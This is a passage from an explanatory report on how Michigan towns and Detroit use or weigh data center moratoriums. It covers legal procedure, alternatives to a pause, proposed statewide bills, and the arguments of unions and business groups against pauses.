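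Other communities have been more careful about procedure. Kalamazoo's planning commission held a hearing in September on adding a moratorium to the zoning code, according to *Kalamazoo works to add data center moratorium to zoning code* (Dunmire, 2026). Garfield Township, near Traverse City, first adopted a general process for enacting moratoriums and then used it for data centers. In *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers* (Milligan, 2026), the township's supervisor, Joe McManus, said other communities had passed "knee-jerk moratoriums" and were losing in court, but he did not name them.

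South Lyon tried to prepare for litigation in its ordinance, which asks owners who think the moratorium has hurt them to tell the council how. Council Member Margaret Kurtzweil, a lawyer, called this "free discovery" because the city could compare an owner's statements with any later lawsuit (Rajkovic, 2026, *City of South Lyon Adopts 12-Month Moratorium on Data Center Applications*).

#### Pontiac

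Pontiac adopted a six-month moratorium on January 21, 2026, which should have ended in July. But Sherman reported in late September that the city was still working on its rules and that the moratorium would expire in January 2027, so the city must have extended the pause or adopted another one.

If Pontiac has no data center rules when the moratorium ends, it can either extend the pause again, which adds legal risk, or accept applications under its old code. East Lansing also extended its moratorium in August while it planned zoning changes (Roth, 2026, *East Lansing extends data center moratorium as it plans zoning changes*).

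These delays give some support to Detroit's longer request. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that six months to a year might be a "pretty tight timeline" for a real regulatory framework. He also said courts have generally accepted moratoriums of that length.

Ending a moratorium quickly also has risks. Mason, near Lansing, lifted its moratorium after four weeks because it had created a new zoning district. Council Member Elaine Ferris said the rules were meant to protect the city from data centers, but opponents saw them as an invitation to data centers and organized a recall. She was due to face voters in November, according to *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026). By August, at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities had faced recall efforts over data centers,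 though most did not reach the ballot.

### Stopping a project without a moratorium

Allen Park's planning commission denied Solstice Data's site plan for a 26-megawatt data center on June 4, after postponing the vote three times (Cunningham, 2026, *Data center site plan denied in Allen Park*). The commission based its denial on the company's noise study, so the decision affects only that application, and other developers can still apply with a better plan.

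In October, officials in Inkster, another Wayne County city, postponed a decision on a data center request. The company then said it would build elsewhere, according to CBS News' *Inkster tables data center request, company drops development in response*. The postponement stopped the project without the city having to reject it and defend that decision.

Even a statement of opposition may discourage a developer. House (2026) reported in *Michigan township rejects data center pitch before talks even begin* that township officials south of Lansing urged developers to "cease all efforts" days after the developers said they were exploring a site. The statement has no legal force, so the township would still need to handle any application under its zoning rules.

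All these methods are less useful in Detroit. Allen Park and Inkster could stop or delay a project because it needed their approval. If Detroit's permitting staff treated a data center on private land as a use by right, no council or commission could vote to deny or postpone it.

Moratoriums also have gaps. Lyon Township approved Project Flex, a large data center complex, before it paused new applications. The University of Michigan plans a computing center in Ypsilanti Township with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but local zoning does not bind the university. In August, the township instead approved a six-month moratorium on large utility structures (Braddock, 2026, *Ypsilanti Township approves moratorium on large utility structures*).

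### Proposals for a statewide halt

State lawmakers proposed both to pause data centers and to end their tax breaks. The table gives the latest action found for each proposal.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest action found |
|--|--|--|
| House Bill 5594 | Bar local and state permits for data centers, and the opening of new ones, until April 1, 2027 | Formal step after introduction, March 3, 2026 |
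| House Bill 5595 | Bar the Michigan Public Service Commission from approving data centers' power contracts and rates until the same date | Introduced Feb. 26, 2026 |
| House Bill 5596 | Make the state zoning law subject to the halt | Introduced in February 2026 |
| Senate Bill 1018 | Impose a halt much like the one in House Bill 5594 | Introduced in June 2026 |
| House Bills 5396–5398 | Repeal the data center tax exemptions | In committee, December 2025 |

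The House moratorium bills had sponsors from both parties. Representative Jennifer Wortz, a Republican, told Planet Detroit that she did not oppose data centers but worried about farmland and about new wind, solar and battery projects in rural areas. Representative Dylan Wegela, a Democrat, also wanted to protect workers from job losses and surveillance caused by AI.

The bills would have halted permits and openings, but the published summaries do not mention a ban on construction that already had permits. Work on the Saline Township project could probably have continued, since it is not due to be finished until 2027. The fine for opening early would have been at most $1,000 a day, according to BillTrack50. The owner of a multibillion-dollar data center could easily pay that, so the ban on permits would have mattered much more.

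Wegela conceded that the halt was unlikely to pass under House Speaker Matt Hall, a Republican, and Governor Gretchen Whitmer, a Democrat. Hall told BridgeDetroit that "we need the data centers," as long as communities had a say and electricity rates did not rise. Whitmer's spokesperson said the governor would veto any bill that prevented economic growth and new jobs.

Jim Runestad, a Republican, introduced the Senate version. Watershed Voice's *Michigan senator introduces statewide data center moratorium package* (2026) gives its end date as April 1, 2027, less than ten months after he introduced it, though news reports called it a one-year moratorium.

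Repealing the tax exemptions would have added up to 6% to the cost of buildings and equipment, which might have sent some developers to other states, but it would not have stopped any project. In *Runestad seeks to repeal data center sales and use tax exemptions*, Senator Jim Runestad also backed repeal, partly because the 2024 laws kept the state's economic development agency from releasing information about data centers that sought or used the exemption.

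By summer, legislative leaders preferred regulation. Michigan Public's *New data center regulations proposed in the Michigan Senate* (2026) describes a package that would regulate data centers without pausing permits. In July, Whitmer offered a similar plan, which Oracle supported. Senator Mallory McMorrow, a sponsor of the Senate package, objected that "pledges are not guaranteed protections," according to Michigan Public's *Whitmer data center proposal echoes legislative Dem plans* (2026).

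None of the records or news reports found shows a vote on the moratorium or repeal bills, before or after the November 2026 election. The bills will die if they don't pass before the legislature's two-year session ends in December. Even if lawmakers passed the halt that month, it would normally take effect about 90 days after the session ended, around the date it was due to expire. Starting it sooner would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

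A new governor takes office in January, so Whitmer's veto threat will no longer matter. But the leading candidates to succeed her mostly proposed conditions on data centers, such as limits on water use and statewide siting standards. Supporters of a halt would also have to introduce new bills.

### The case against pauses

Construction unions argue that moratoriums take work away from their members. At Lansing's meeting, Jason Brown of UA Local 333, which represents plumbers and pipefitters, said a moratorium made the city seem "unwilling to hear any new ideas" about growth. Jeremy Garza, who cast the only vote against the moratorium, asked why the council was singling out data centers when other companies also cause noise and use water.

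Garza's question is a good argument for noise and water rules for every industry, but a weaker one against a pause, because a city may still need to decide how a large data center fits into its zoning code.

Technology companies "look for communities that want us," Steve DelBianco of the industry group NetChoice told BridgeDetroit. The developers withdrew from Howell Township and Inkster, which suggests he is right. Whether either community lost out depends on how much tax the project would have paid and what else might use the land.

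Moratoriums elsewhere in southeast Michigan reduce the risk that Detroit would lose projects to its neighbors. In the CLOSUP survey, 64% of jurisdictions in the region had a moratorium, and another 17% were considering one. A developer turned away from Detroit could still find a site nearby, but it would have fewer places to look than in 2024.

The Detroit Regional Chamber, a business group, supports data centers as an investment the region needs to stay competitive. Its *New Polling More Favorable to Data Centers* cites a national Politico poll in which 37% supported a data center in their area and 28% opposed it, and suggests that the opposition comes from a vocal minority. But Government Technology reported that most of the 600 likely Michigan voters in the chamber's own May poll did not want a data center near them, though fewer objected if there were safeguards such as a guarantee that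 electric rates would not rise.

Business groups can cite that second result as evidence that opposition can change, while supporters of a pause can reply that a city needs time to put the safeguards in place. Benson made a similar reply in June after a Washington Post editorial criticized Detroit for a not-in-my-backyard attitude. He said the vote was about strong regulations, not rejecting development, according to Planet Detroit (2026).

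Some communities have accepted the arguments against a pause. Lowell Township, near Grand Rapids, rejected a moratorium in May, according to Michigan Public's *Why one Michigan township just rejected data centers* (2026). The next day, Meridian Township, east of Lansing, unanimously adopted a six-month moratorium, although it had received no data center proposals.

The Citizens Research Council of Michigan accepts moratoriums but warns that a community that uses them to delay projects indefinitely may regret it if developers lose interest and the tax revenue goes elsewhere. It also thinks delay could work, because Michigan's grid can take only a limited number of hyperscale projects before it needs more generating capacity.

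### How Detroit's request compares

The research council recommends that a moratorium have a narrow scope, explain the specific threat it addresses and set an end date. Detroit's request does poorly on all three because its scope is broad, its reasons are general and it has no start date. If a binding ordinance had these faults, a developer could use them to challenge it in court.

Lansing is the best comparison for legal form. Like Detroit, it has a strong elected mayor who runs the city's departments, but its council passed the moratorium itself. In many townships this division of power hardly exists, because the elected board both makes the rules and oversees the staff who apply them.

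Detroit has roughly 650,000 residents, nearly five times as many as Sterling Heights, the largest city on WKAR's February list. It has more planners than a rural township, but also more zoning districts, more existing data centers and more people to consult. That could justify a somewhat longer pause than a township needs, though probably not one four times as long.

A hyperscale project is less likely in Detroit than in places such as Howell Township, where a developer had more than 1,000 acres. But many communities with little open land have also paused data centers. South Lyon's mayor, Stephen Kennedy, said the city's ordinance would let it limit a data center's size and that in most cases a data center "wouldn't be feasible" there. The mid-sized proposals elsewhere in Wayne County, such as Solstice's in Allen Park and Raeden's in Gibraltar, are the most relevant to Detroit because either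 would fit on an old industrial site.
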